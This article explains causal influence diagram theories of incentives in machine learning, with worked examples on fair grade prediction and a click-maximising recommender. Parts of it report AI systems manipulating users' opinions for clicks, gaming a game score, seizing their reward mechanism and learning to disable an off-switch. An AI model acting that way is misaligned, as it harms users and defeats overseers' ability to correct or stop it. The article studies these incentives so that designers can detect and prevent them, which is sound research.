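# Causal theories of incentives in machine learning, from fairness to AI safety

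## Incentive problems and the diagrams used to analyse them

Designers of a machine learning system usually choose an objective, a quantity such as accuracy or the number of clicks, and training then adjusts the system to maximise it. An incentive problem arises when the objective rewards behaviour that the designers do not want. Causal theories of incentives are methods for finding such problems from a description of what causes what in the system's surroundings. Since 2019, researchers at DeepMind, the University of Oxford and elsewhere have developed one such theory based on causal influence diagrams. They propose it as a common language for problems that fairness research and AI safety research have mostly treated separately.

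Two invented cases recur in this literature, and Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) describe both in *Agent Incentives*. In the fairness case, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades and decides whom to admit based on the predictions. The university wants accurate predictions but does not want to treat applicants differently because of their race or gender. The predictor receives each applicant's gender and high school but not their race. In this imagined cohort, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and their education affects their later grade. Gender has no effect on grades. A predictor rewarded only for accuracy does better if it uses the high school, which makes its predictions depend on race.

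The safety example is a recommender system that picks a series of posts to show a user. Its designers want posts that suit the user's interests, and they measure success in clicks. They do not want the system to make clicks easier to get by shifting the user's opinions with polarising posts. But an agitated user's clicks may be easier to predict, and if so, posts that stir up strong emotions raise the click rate.

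Neither case involves a programming error, a prejudiced designer or a shortage of data. More data would only make the predictor use the high school more precisely. A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it decides, and it is optimal if no other policy scores higher on the objective. An incentive is a property that every optimal policy must have. The term does not imply that the system has wishes or plans. A predictor trained on a handful of applicants might also pick up a chance correlation between gender and grades. That would be a fault but not an incentive, because the objective does not reward it and some optimal policies ignore gender. Carey (2024), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, cites an agent trained on the racing game Coast Runners that learned to raise its score by repeatedly collecting the same power-ups and did not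 complete the course.

Incentives can be analysed without knowing how a system works internally. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, assume only that the system is capable enough to do what helps it reach its goal, and they acknowledge that the resulting predictions are imperfect. But the analysis needs a description of the system's surroundings, because the same goal can require different actions in different surroundings. For example, an altitude that is safe for a helicopter may not be safe for an aeroplane. The description must be at least partly causal. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, cite a result that some incentives cannot be inferred without a causal model.

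### A causal model of the recommender

The starting point is the structural causal model, as formulated by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each variable in the model has a function that computes its value from its direct causes, called its parents, and from a random term of its own. The random terms represent everything the model leaves out, and they are independent of one another. No variable may cause itself, directly or through other variables.

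A small version of the recommender has three variables: the posts $D$, which are either political or apolitical, the user's opinion $O$, and the number of clicks $U$. With $\mathcal{E}$ for the random terms, the model reads

$$D = \pi(\mathcal{E}^D), \qquad O = f^O(D, \mathcal{E}^O), \qquad U = f^U(D, O, \mathcal{E}^U).$$

Posts affect opinion, and both affect clicks. Once the values of the random terms are known, every other variable can be calculated, so the probabilities of the random terms determine those of all the other variables.

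In an invented example, half of all users are excitable. Only excitable users become agitated, and only when they see political posts. In a batch of political posts, a calm user clicks on two and an agitated user clicks on six. In a batch of apolitical posts, either user clicks on three. The recommender currently shows everyone political posts, so half the users click six times and half click twice, for an average of four.

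An intervention, written $do(D = d)$, sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves the model's other functions unchanged. It replaces the variable's own function with a constant, so the variable no longer depends on its usual causes. A soft intervention replaces the function with a new function instead. An example would be a calming notice that halves the share of users whom political posts agitate. Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. In an example that Carey uses, a lawn sprinkler runs half of the time and makes the grass healthy. Seeing healthy grass raises the probability that the sprinkler is on to 90 per cent, but transplanting healthy grass onto the lawn leaves that probability at 50 per cent.

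A variable's value under an intervention is called its potential response and is written with a subscript. If $d$ stands for apolitical posts, $O_d$ is the opinion a user would hold after seeing them, which in the example is calm for every user. The resulting number of clicks, $U_d$, is three. Switching from political to apolitical posts would therefore lower the average number of clicks per user by one.

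That comparison mixes two effects, because the posts affect clicks both directly and through opinions. The nested counterfactual $U_{O_d}$ separates them. It is the number of clicks that the present posts would receive if each user held the opinion they would have held after different posts. For a given user, the calculation holds the random terms fixed and first finds the opinion $o$ that apolitical posts would have produced. It then returns to the original situation, keeps the political posts, sets the opinion to $o$ and computes the clicks. In the example, every user is now calm and looking at political posts, which gives two clicks. Half of the original four clicks therefore depend on agitation. Apolitical posts receive three clicks, so political posts receive more only because of their effect on opinions.

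In reality, no user can read one set of posts while being as calm as a different set would have made them, so the framework needs structural functions as well as probabilities. Pearl distinguishes three levels of question: what one variable indicates about another, what would follow from an intervention, and what would have happened to the same individual if things had been different. Answers at one level do not settle questions at the next. For example, a trial might find that half the users shown political posts become agitated, and so do half of those shown apolitical posts. The same people might be agitated either way, in which case the posts have no effect. Equally, political posts might agitate one half of the population and apolitical posts the other half, in which case the choice of posts affects everyone. A trial that shows each user only one kind of post cannot distinguish these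 cases, but a structural model has to specify one of them. Carey acknowledges that statisticians have criticised such "cross-world" quantities because they rest on assumptions that no experiment can test, but still uses them.

### Leaving the decision open

A structural causal model describes a world in which the recommender already follows some rule. Studying incentives means leaving that rule unspecified and asking which rule best serves the objective. A causal influence diagram (CID) is a causal graph with three kinds of node. Decision nodes, drawn as rectangles, are what the system chooses. Utility nodes, usually drawn as diamonds, are what it is trained to maximise, and they have no outgoing arrows. All other nodes are ordinary variables. An arrow into a decision is an information link, meaning that the system observes that variable before it decides. Every other arrow represents a causal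 influence, and the arrows never form a cycle. The variables in the two cases are sorted into these kinds of node as follows.

| | Grade predictor | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Predicted grade | Posts to show |
| Utility | Accuracy of the prediction | Clicks |
| Observed before deciding | Gender, high school | The system's model of the user's opinions |
| Other variables | Race, education, actual grade | Original opinions, influenced opinions |

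In the predictor's diagram, arrows run from race to high school to education to grade, and both the actual and the predicted grade affect accuracy. In the recommender's diagram, the original opinions affect both the influenced opinions and the system's model of the original opinions. The posts affect the influenced opinions, and both affect the clicks.

A structural causal influence model (SCIM, pronounced "skim") adds to the diagram a function for every variable except the decision, along with the probabilities of the random terms. The decision's function is the policy, which may use the observations and a random term of its own, so the system can randomise its decision. Adding a policy $\pi$ turns the SCIM back into an ordinary structural causal model, in which all the interventions and counterfactuals above are defined and the expected utility $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$ can be computed,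 where $\mathcal{U}$ is the sum of all utility variables. An optimal policy maximises this expectation.

In the small recommender, showing everyone political posts yields an average of four clicks, showing everyone apolitical posts yields three, and randomising between the two yields something in between, so the only optimal policy is to show everyone political posts. If excitability is made a separate variable with an information link to the decision, the recommender can show political posts to excitable users, for six clicks, and apolitical posts to the others, for three. The average rises to 4.5, and the optimal policy changes even though the users are the same. When several policies are optimal, a feature counts as an incentive only if all of them share it.

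### What a graph can settle without numbers

Designers often know which variables affect which, because they built part of the system, but they seldom know the exact functions relating them. Much of the theory therefore concerns what follows from the diagram alone. The main tool is d-separation, a test of whether two variables must be independent once certain others are known. The test is based on three patterns that can occur along a path in a graph.

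A chain is a sequence such as race → high school → education. Race helps predict education only when the school is unknown, because knowing the middle variable blocks the path. In a fork, one cause has two effects. For example, a user's original opinions influence both the system's model of those opinions and the user's later opinions, so the model helps predict the later opinions. Knowing the original opinions blocks this path too, and the model then adds no further information.

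In a collider, by contrast, two unrelated variables affect a third, and knowing the third makes them informative about each other. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) borrows an example from Pearl in which a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, which prompts a call from the security company. Burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated, but a householder who knows the alarm has sounded and then hears of an earthquake has less reason to fear a burglar. Knowing only about an effect of the alarm, such as the call, has the same result.

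A set of known variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in the set, or a collider for which neither the middle variable nor any of its direct or indirect effects is in the set. The set d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. Thomas Verma and Pearl showed in 1988 that d-separated variables are independent, given the set, in every model with that graph. If the set leaves any path open, the two variables are dependent, given the set, in at least one model with the graph, and Christopher Meek showed in 1995 that they are dependent in almost all such models.

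A graphical criterion for an incentive is a similar test that uses only the diagram to either rule the incentive out or flag it as possible. The criterion is sound if any incentive it rules out is absent from every model with that diagram. It is complete if every incentive it flags occurs in some model with that diagram, so no other test using only the diagram could correctly rule out more. Neither property alone is enough to make a criterion useful, because a test can be sound by flagging everything or complete by flagging nothing.

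Even a criterion with both properties shows only that an incentive is possible. The recommender's diagram has a path from posts through influenced opinions to clicks, so a sound criterion has to flag opinions as something the system may gain by changing. With the numbers used above, the system does gain. If agitated users instead clicked on two political posts, as many as calm users do, the arrows would stay the same, but opinions would no longer affect clicks and the best policy would be to show apolitical posts. The same diagram fits both models, and countless others, because it doesn't show how strong an influence is. The firm guarantees come from missing arrows, since no choice of numbers could create the incentive if no path ran from posts through opinions to clicks. How often a flagged incentive is really present is an open question. Carey suggests that an argument like Meek's might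 answer it, but nobody has yet supplied one.

### From decision aid to prediction

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, a field that helps people and organisations make good decisions. In 1966 Ronald Howard, one of its founders, defined the value of learning a fact before deciding, and over the next two decades he and others developed the diagrams to lay out and solve decisions. The arrows had a causal meaning downstream of the decision, where the analyst needed it, but elsewhere they might record only a correlation. In 2002 the statistician Philip Dawid described a version with functions in place of probabilities, which is essentially the later SCIM. Psychologists then used diagrams with causal arrows to model human decisions.

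In 2019 Everitt and colleagues used diagrams to predict what a system trained on a given objective will tend to do, rather than to work out what a decision-maker ought to do. All the arrows in their diagrams are causal. Their examples already covered both fairness and AI safety, with a classifier for job applications that should not use a candidate's ethnicity and a learning agent that should not take control of its own reward mechanism. They defined a system as having an observation incentive on a variable if it could score higher by observing the variable before deciding, and an intervention incentive if it could score higher by being able to set the variable at will.

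A year later Carey and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 2019 paper, found that these definitions included incentives for things the system cannot observe or bring about. Under the definitions, a chess program always has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it has no way to cause it. A pilot has an observation incentive on the aircraft's altitude, even if the altitude sensors are beyond repair. These incentives correctly describe what would be useful to the program and the pilot, but they don't help predict what either will do.

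The 2020 paper illustrates the fix with a lecturer who cares about test results and decides whether to put a lecture online. Student illness affects the results by lowering attendance. The lecturer would benefit from knowing about the illness or preventing it, but can do neither. Under the 2019 definitions, both incentives still apply to illness. The new definitions replace them with a response incentive, which requires a path from the variable to the decision, and a control incentive, which requires a path from the decision to the variable. Illness has neither path, so neither incentive applies. Expressing what a decision achieves through one particular variable requires nested counterfactuals, which the 2019 probability tables could not provide, so the paper introduced the SCIM.

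*Agent Incentives*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2021, merged the two lines of work. It kept both pairs of concepts, using the older pair to measure what would be useful to a system and giving them their traditional names, "value of information" and "value of control". It also renamed the control incentive the instrumental control incentive. Everitt, Carey and colleagues explain in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* that the new name distinguishes control that is a means to utility from control that is a side effect. The AAAI paper gives graphical criteria for all four concepts and proves them sound and complete when there is a single decision. PyCID, a free software library, applies these criteria automatically. A journal-length version, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, appeared as a chapter of Carey's thesis and then in a version dated June 2025.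 It extends the definitions from single variables to sets of variables, compares them with accounts of intention, and adds a concept for side effects and a first treatment of several decisions.

### Six demands on a general theory

The ambitions of this work have grown with it. Everitt, Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, hope for a theory of agency that would explain how agents arise, how to recognise them and how to shape them. They observe that influence and response are causal notions, and that fairness, manipulation and intention build on such notions. A general theory of incentives is narrower than a theory of agency. The two running cases and the false start of 2019 suggest what a designer should be able to learn from it.

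1. It should identify what a decision responds to. A response to race is a fault in an admissions system, while a response to a shutdown instruction is a requirement for a system under human control, so the concept itself has to be neutral between the two.

2. It should identify what a decision influences, whether that is a user's opinions, the way the system's reward is produced or the behaviour of the person who supervises it.

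3. Among those influences it should separate means from side effects. A recommender may shift opinions because the shift brings in clicks. It may also shift them when nothing depends on it, for instance, as Carey suggests, if the most persuasive videos happen to be the ones a user would have clicked on anyway. The harm to the user may be the same, but a change to the objective that removes the motive in the former case need not prevent the effect in the latter.

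4. It should distinguish what a system is able to do from what it would be useful for the system to do. The chess program and its opponent's resignation belong here.

5. It should cover people and systems that adapt. Families who learn that a university's predictor uses the high school may choose schools accordingly, and the diagram drawn before they knew is then wrong. Carey warns that when another party observes a policy and reacts to it strategically, influence can travel along paths that the original graph does not show, and incentives can appear that a single-agent criterion would have ruled out.

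6. It should bear on what trained systems really do. The definitions concern optimal policies, and training may stop well short of one or follow a path of its own. In tests in small simulated environments that *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* reports, some learning algorithms learned to disable their off-switch and others did not. The difference lay in which causal effects of an interruption each algorithm's update rule took into account.

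## What an optimal decision responds to

The claim that the grade predictor depends on race, which is not one of its inputs, can mean two things. One is that the predictor would score higher if it also received each applicant's race, in which case race has value of information. The other is that every optimal predictor would give some applicants a different prediction if their race were different, in which case there is a response incentive on race. The two properties often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

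The following numbers, invented for illustration, produce both mismatches. Applicants belong to two racial groups of equal size, group 1 and group 2. School A takes 80 per cent of group 1 and 30 per cent of group 2, and everyone else attends school B. Later grades average 80 for students from school A and 70 for students from school B, whatever their race, and gender has no effect. The predictor's loss is the squared difference between the predicted and the actual grade, so the only optimal prediction for applicants with identical inputs is their average grade.

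Students from the same school still earn different grades, so some error is unavoidable. The table shows the average squared error beyond that minimum.

| Inputs besides gender | Best prediction | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|
| School | 80 for school A, 70 for school B | 0 |
| School and race | 80 for school A, 70 for school B | 0 |
| None | 75.5 for everyone | 24.75 |
| Race | 78 for group 1, 73 for group 2 | 18.5 |

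When the predictor receives the school, adding race doesn't improve its predictions, because the average grade within a school doesn't depend on race. The predictions still respond to race. For example, if an applicant from group 1 attends school A but would have attended school B as a member of group 2, their predicted grade is 80 but would have been 70 in group 2. A change of race would change the school of at least half of all applicants, whatever the structural functions, because the two groups' shares at school A differ by 50 percentage points.

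With the school hidden, everyone gets a prediction of 75.5, and changing someone's race would not alter it. But race would now be useful for prediction, because the two groups' average grades are 78 and 73, each 2.5 points from 75.5. A predictor that received race would reduce its average squared error by 2.5², or 6.25.

### Material and requisite observations

Both concepts build on a simpler one, which concerns the observations a system already has. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues adopt a definition by the decision analyst Ross Shachter. Let $\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M})$ be the highest expected utility that any policy can reach in a model $\mathcal{M}$, and let $\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}$ be the same model without the information link from $X$ to the decision $D$. The observation $X$ is material if

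$$\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}) < \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}).$$

The comparison is between the best policy with an observation and the best policy without it. In the illustration, gender is immaterial but the school is material, because losing the school adds 24.75 to the error even after the predictor switches to predicting 75.5 for everyone.

Materiality depends on the numbers in the model. Its counterpart for the diagram alone is the requisite observation. Let $\mathbf{U}^D$ stand for the utility nodes that the decision can affect, and let $\mathbf{K}$ contain the decision and every observation except $X$. If $\mathbf{K}$ d-separates $X$ from those utilities, written

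$$X \perp \mathbf{U}^D \mid \mathbf{K},$$

then $X$ is nonrequisite. Otherwise it is requisite. The decision belongs among the known variables because any observation can affect utility by way of the decision, and that route has no bearing on whether the observation is informative.

The high school is requisite because the path from school through education and grade to accuracy is a chain whose middle variables are unknown. Gender is nonrequisite because every path from it to accuracy is blocked. Its only arrow leads to the predicted grade. One path continues from there directly to accuracy, and the known prediction blocks it. Another goes from the predicted grade back to the school and then through education and grade to accuracy. The predicted grade is a collider on this path, so knowing it opens the path at that point, but the school is a fork whose value is known, which blocks the path.

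An observation can be informative and still be nonrequisite. Everitt and colleagues (2019) describe a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The system observes a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance calculated from that count. The estimate is related to the user's physical activity, but it adds no information beyond the step count.

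Conversely, two observations can matter together even if neither is material by itself. Suppose the grade predictor receives the name of the school from two application forms, both of which are always correct. Losing either form doesn't increase its error, so neither is material, but losing both adds 24.75 to the error. Both forms are requisite because nothing in the diagram guarantees that they always agree, so the graphical test keeps both. More generally, it is safe to drop all nonrequisite observations at once. If a group of observations were jointly informative, an open path would lead from a utility to the group. That path would reach one member first, and that member would be requisite by itself.

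### Value of information

Value of information extends materiality to variables that the system does not observe. A variable $X$ has value of information if it is material once an information link from $X$ to the decision is added to the model. The other functions do not change, because a decision has no function until someone chooses a policy. $X$ can be any variable that is not an effect of the decision, since the link would otherwise create a cycle. In the illustration, race has a value of information of 6.25 when the predictor does not observe the school and zero when it does.

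The graphical criterion follows the same two steps. A diagram admits value of information for $X$ when $X$ has value of information in at least one model with that diagram. For a diagram with one decision, this holds if and only if $X$ would be a requisite observation after adding a link from $X$ to the decision. The school blocks every informative path from race to accuracy if the predictor receives it, but otherwise the path from race through school, education and grade is open.

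The criterion is sound because of d-separation. If the decision and the other observations d-separate $X$ from utility, then once their values are fixed, expected utility does not depend on $X$. An optimal policy that uses $X$ therefore stays optimal if it receives a fixed value instead. Enrico Fagiuoli and Marco Zaffalon proved soundness in 1998, and Steffen Lauritzen and Dennis Nilsson proved it in a more general setting in 2001. They wanted to simplify the search for a good policy by discarding useless inputs.

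Completeness is harder to prove, because the completeness of d-separation guarantees only that an open path makes $X$ and utility dependent in some model. An observation can be related to utility and still be useless. Suppose that students from both schools averaged 75 but grades from school B were more spread out. The school would then indicate how large the prediction error was likely to be, so utility would depend on the school, but the best prediction would still be 75 for everyone. A completeness proof has to find a model in which the observation changes the best decision and raises the utility the system can reach.

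Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen attempted a proof in 1999 but established only the dependence. Everitt and colleagues give what they believe is the first correct proof. Two teams, both including the computer scientist Elias Bareinboim, found the result independently in 2020. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) contains the first completeness result for diagrams with several decisions.

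The proof constructs a guessing game with coins. A simple case has two fair coins, $S^0$ and $S^1$, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$. The system observes the first coin, $W = S^0$, and whether the two coins match, $O^1 = S^0 S^1$. Its decision $D$ is a guess at the second coin, and its utility is $D \cdot S^1$, which is $1$ if the guess is right and $-1$ if it is wrong. The two observations together determine the second coin, because $W \cdot O^1 = S^0 S^0 S^1 = S^1$, but neither alone gives any information about it. A system with both observations can always earn 1, while a system without $W$ earns zero on average, so $W$ is material.

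In the diagram, the match is a collider between the two coins. A longer open path may contain $m$ colliders, each with an observation that depends on it. The proof places a coin at each fork and lets each observation $O^i$ record whether two neighbouring coins match. The best decision is then

$$D = W \cdot O^1 \cdot O^2 \cdots O^m = S^m,$$

because every coin except the last appears twice in the product and cancels out. Every open path has this structure, so the same recipe works whenever the criterion flags a variable. Few real settings resemble the resulting model, but completeness requires only that one such model exist.

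### The response incentive

A policy responds to a variable $X$ if there is an intervention $do(X = x)$ and a setting $\varepsilon$ of the random terms for which

$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon).$$

There is a response incentive on $X$ if every optimal policy responds to changes in $X$. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe these changes as "post-policy interventions" because they happen after the policy is in place, when the system cannot choose a new one. Value of information, by contrast, compares two situations in which the system has different inputs and uses the best policy for each.

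An optimal decision responds to a variable only if the variable affects an observation that is worth using. Carey and colleagues give the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online, who knows the number of graduate students on the course and the reviews of a recent paper. The number of graduate students affects attendance, so it has a response incentive. The lecturer could also base the decision on the reviews, but they have no response incentive because they have no bearing on test results.

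The minimal reduction of a diagram is the diagram without the information links from nonrequisite observations. A diagram with one decision admits a response incentive on $X$ if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from $X$ to the decision. In the grade predictor, the reduction removes the link from gender and keeps the link from the high school. The path from race through the school to the predicted grade remains, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race but not on gender.

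The soundness proof uses the fact that nonrequisite observations can all be removed at once, so some optimal policy uses only requisite observations. If the minimal reduction has no directed path from $X$ to the decision, an intervention on $X$ cannot affect anything this policy uses, and its decisions stay the same. Other optimal policies may respond to $X$, but one optimal policy that does not is enough to rule out the incentive.

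The completeness proof uses the coin game again, with a variable $X$ added upstream of the first observation. Normally $X = 1$, and the observation is $W = X \cdot S^0$. Setting $X$ to zero makes $W$ zero too, which removes the information about the first coin. No policy can then do better than chance, so expected utility falls from 1 to 0. The intervention does not affect the coin that the system has to guess, so utility can fall only if the decision changes for some setting of the random terms. Every optimal policy therefore responds to $X$.

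The case of the two application forms shows why the criterion follows paths instead of testing one input at a time. An optimal predictor could use either form and ignore the other, so neither form has a response incentive. But every optimal predictor must use at least one of them, so there is a response incentive on the school and, through the school, on race. An auditor who removed one form at a time would find no loss of accuracy and might wrongly conclude that the predictions do not depend on the school.

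### What the arrows have to mean

A variable can be useful to observe even if changing it would not affect the decision, because an effect carries information about its cause. Everitt and colleagues add dirty gym clothes, an effect of exercise, to the calorie example. Observing the clothes would help the system, especially if the user does not wear the tracker at the gym, so they have value of information. But dirtying them by other means would not change the step count or the recommendation, so there is no response incentive on them.

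The results on materiality and value of information therefore hold for influence diagrams whose arrows record only statistical relationships, while the response incentive needs causal arrows. For example, someone could reverse the arrow between race and school and describe the same invented applicants by starting from the schools, with group 1 making up about 73 per cent of school A and 22 per cent of school B. All the probabilities and values of information would stay the same, but the diagram would have no directed path from race to the prediction, so the response incentive on race would disappear. Everitt and colleagues use a similar reversal to show that the arrows must be causal upstream of the decision as well as downstream. Decision analysts had not usually required the upstream arrows to be causal.

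Even with the arrows in the right direction, a decision can respond to a variable to which it is statistically unrelated. Suppose that school A took half of each group. Race would then be statistically unrelated to school or grades, and observing it would not improve the prediction even if the school were hidden. A change of race might still move some applicants from school A to school B and an equal number the other way. The prediction for each of them would change, but the applicants' records would not show this.

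Value of information is still a useful warning when there is no response incentive. When the school is hidden, the predictor could gain 6.25 from race, and it could gain the same amount from any input that reveals race. If the university later adds applicants' names, and the names identify the group exactly, the best predictions become 78 and 73, and the response incentive on race returns. Everitt and colleagues point out that predictors often get access to such information through correlations nobody anticipated, and that checking value of information may reveal the problem early.

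### Responding in the right way

Counterfactual fairness forbids any response to race, so a response incentive on race is enough to show a conflict. When a designer wants a response, as with a shutdown command, the incentive is only a small part of what they need. The definition requires the decision to change under some intervention and some setting of the random terms, but it does not specify the direction of the change or how often it occurs.

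Everitt and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn more when the forecast is sunny. The same diagram would fit a neighbour who wanted his grass to die and so watered less in sunny weather. Both men have a response incentive on the forecast and on the weather behind it. Likewise, a system that did the opposite of every command would still be responding to them.

A response incentive also doesn't specify the size of the response. If the average grades from the two schools differed by 0.1 points instead of 10, every optimal predictor would still respond to the school, and through it to race. But a predictor that ignored the school would add only about 0.0025 to its squared error, and a trained system that was only close to optimal might well ignore it. Value of information does measure how much a system would lose by leaving out an observation.

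Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that graphical analysis can distinguish only between some response and none. They suggest that a future "causal mechanism design" might work out how to reward appropriate responses. In Carey's analysis of shutdown, the system is guaranteed not to harm its overseer if it is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant, conditions that a response incentive does not ensure.

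## When an objective rewards unfair decisions

Whether a response to race is unfair depends on what fairness requires. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a standard that suits the framework well, because it also concerns what would happen if someone's race were different. A decision about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. In the notation of influence diagrams, a policy $\pi$ is counterfactually fair with respect to a sensitive attribute $A$ if

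$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(D_{a'} = d \mid \mathbf{pa}^D, a) = \Pr\nolimits_\pi(D = d \mid \mathbf{pa}^D, a)$$

for every decision $d$, every alternative value $a'$ of the attribute, and every combination of observations $\mathbf{pa}^D$ and actual attribute $a$ that can occur.

Both sides of the equation concern people who actually belong to group $a$. The right side is the probability of the decision with their actual attribute, and the left side is its probability if their attribute had been $a'$. Comparing applicants from two groups who attend the same school would measure something different, because those applicants may differ in whatever else led them to that school.

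To apply the definition to the grade example, suppose that a random number between 0 and 100 stands for everything besides race that determines an applicant's school. Members of group 1 attend school A if their number is below 80, and members of group 2 if it is below 30. An applicant from group 1 at school A must have a number below 80. If the applicant's race is changed to group 2, the applicant attends school A only if that number is also below 30, which has probability 30/80. The predicted grade would therefore be 80 with a probability of 37.5 per cent and 70 otherwise. The actual prediction is 80 for certain, so the predictor is counterfactually unfair.

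The standard applies to individuals, so a policy that favours half the members of a group and harms the other half violates it, even if the average effect is zero.

### Possible and rewarded unfairness

Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if there is a response incentive on that attribute. The equivalence needs a proof because counterfactual fairness compares probabilities, while a response is a change in the decision when the random terms are held fixed. Suppose that admitting and rejecting a candidate are equally good for the objective, and a policy tosses a coin to choose. If heads means admission for one racial group and rejection for the other, changing the candidate's race reverses the outcome of any given toss. The policy therefore responds to race, but it is counterfactually fair because the chance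 of admission is one half either way.

The proof converts any fair optimal policy into an optimal policy that does not respond to race. It starts by listing, for each set of observations, the decisions that the fair policy makes with positive probability. Fairness ensures that changing someone's race leaves their list unchanged. The new policy ranks all decisions in a fixed order and always takes the highest-ranked one on the list, so it is still optimal and makes the same decision whatever the person's race. Conversely, an optimal policy that never responds to race is fair because race does not change its decisions.

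Kusner and colleagues had already given a graphical test for their definition. A decision is counterfactually fair if it depends only on variables that the attribute does not affect, directly or indirectly. Unfairness is therefore possible only if a directed path leads from the attribute to the decision. In the grade example, both race and gender have such paths, so this test flags both. The response incentive criterion flags only race, because although a predictor could mark women down, the objective would not reward it for doing so.

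The older test gives a stronger assurance than the incentive criterion. If it clears an attribute, no predictor with those inputs can be counterfactually unfair, however badly trained. If the incentive criterion clears an attribute, at least one optimal predictor is fair, but another optimal predictor or a poorly trained one may not be. The university could get the stronger assurance for gender by withholding gender from the predictor, which would not reduce accuracy. For race, it would have to withhold the school.

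### The price of hiding the school

Hiding the school adds 24.75 to the average squared error. Everyone then receives the same prediction, whatever their race, so the university can no longer use the predictions to rank applicants. The schools and the two groups' later grades are no more equal than before.

This fairness is also lost if names identify the group exactly, because the response incentive on race returns. A less reliable input is enough to bring it back. Suppose that race affects where applicants live, and a neighbourhood code indicates the right group for 90 per cent of applicants in each group. The best predictions are then 77.5 and 73.5, and the error falls by 4.

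The new predictions are worse in one respect than those the university wanted to avoid. When the predictor used the school, it predicted 80 for two applicants from school A, whatever their race. When it uses names instead, it predicts 78 for one and 73 for the other, although both can expect the same later grade.

An input can also indicate race without being an effect of it. If the mother's race affects both the applicant's race and where the family lives, changing only the applicant's race leaves the neighbourhood unchanged, so a predictor can use the neighbourhood and still meet the definition. Kusner and colleagues argue that the problem is then the list of sensitive attributes, which should normally include the causes of any attribute on it, such as the mother's race.

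A predictor can also meet the standard by adjusting its inputs instead of hiding them. Using survey data on 21,790 students from 163 US law schools, Kusner and colleagues predicted first-year grades from entrance exam scores and earlier grades. They assumed that race and sex affected both inputs, so hiding every affected input would have left nothing to predict from. Instead, they estimated each input from race and sex, subtracted the estimate from the actual value, and used the difference to make the prediction. This predictor was less accurate, with a root mean squared error of 0.918, compared with 0.894 for one that omitted only race and sex and 0.873 for one that used everything.

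The subtraction raised the error to about 5 per cent above that of the predictor that used every input. But it makes the predictions fair only if race and sex shift everyone's scores by fixed amounts, so that a student's remainder would be the same if the student had belonged to another group. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that even experimental data cannot in general confirm such assumptions.

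### Fair labels, unfair predictions

In the grade example, the predictor reproduces a difference that already exists in the outcomes. Kusner and colleagues also describe a case where the predictions are unfair even though the outcomes are fair. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also tend to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that predicts accidents from a car's colour alone will charge members of this group more.

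If the insurer uses race as well as colour, it can subtract the part of the colour preference that is due to race. In a linear model, what remains depends only on aggressiveness, and the prediction does not respond to race even though race is an input. The graphical criterion still flags race because race affects the prediction both directly and through colour, and the diagram cannot show that these two effects cancel in the linear model.

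Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, give a general account of unfairness that the predictor adds. The labels $Y$ are the outcomes that a system learns to predict, and $\hat{Y}$ is its prediction. The difference in the average value of a variable $V$ between a marginalised group $a_1$ and a baseline group $a_0$ is its average total variation,

$$\mathrm{ATV}(V) = \mathbb{E}(V \mid a_1) - \mathbb{E}(V \mid a_0).$$

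Introduced total variation compares the size of this gap in the predictions and in the labels:

$$\mathrm{ITV} = |\mathrm{ATV}(\hat{Y})| - |\mathrm{ATV}(Y)|.$$

It is positive if the groups differ more in their predictions than in their actual outcomes.

Their first example is a model that predicts from applicants' degrees whether they will pass a hiring test. Of the male applicants, 80 per cent have a degree in mathematics and 20 per cent in statistics, and for female applicants the shares are reversed. Mathematicians have a 51 per cent chance of passing and statisticians 49 per cent, so the pass rates of men and women differ by only 1.2 percentage points. If the model minimises squared error, it predicts 0.51 for mathematicians and 0.49 for statisticians, and the gap between its average predictions for men and women is also 0.012. If the model must predict pass or fail and its objective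 counts correct predictions, it predicts a pass for every mathematician and a fail for every statistician. The gap grows to 0.6, which gives an introduced total variation of 0.588.

#### When the objective rewards a larger gap

Ashurst and colleagues call introduced total variation incentivised when every optimal predictor has it. If the loss function is left open, a diagram allows this incentive if and only if some requisite input is d-connected to the sensitive attribute, meaning that the two can be statistically related. There need not be a directed path from the attribute. The condition is necessary because some optimal predictor uses only requisite inputs, and if none of those is related to the attribute, its average prediction is the same for both groups.

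The completeness proof constructs a model with a positive gap for each kind of diagram that meets the condition. In the simplest model, an input reveals the group exactly, and the label is positive with probability 0.49 in one group and 0.51 in the other. The best yes-or-no predictor predicts yes for everyone in one group and no for everyone in the other, so the difference between the groups grows from 0.02 in the labels to 1 in the predictions.

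The condition is easy to meet, but a suitable loss function rules out many of these cases. Ashurst and colleagues call a loss P-admissible if the optimal prediction under it is the expected label given the inputs, as with squared error and cross-entropy. A P-admissible loss can incentivise introduced total variation only if the attribute is not already an input and would be informative about the label given the existing inputs. This is the graphical condition for value of information. If knowing the attribute would not change the expected label, the average prediction in each group equals that group's average label, so the predictions do not widen the gap between groups. In the hiring example, gender adds no information about the label once the degree is known, so squared error was enough to remove the problem.

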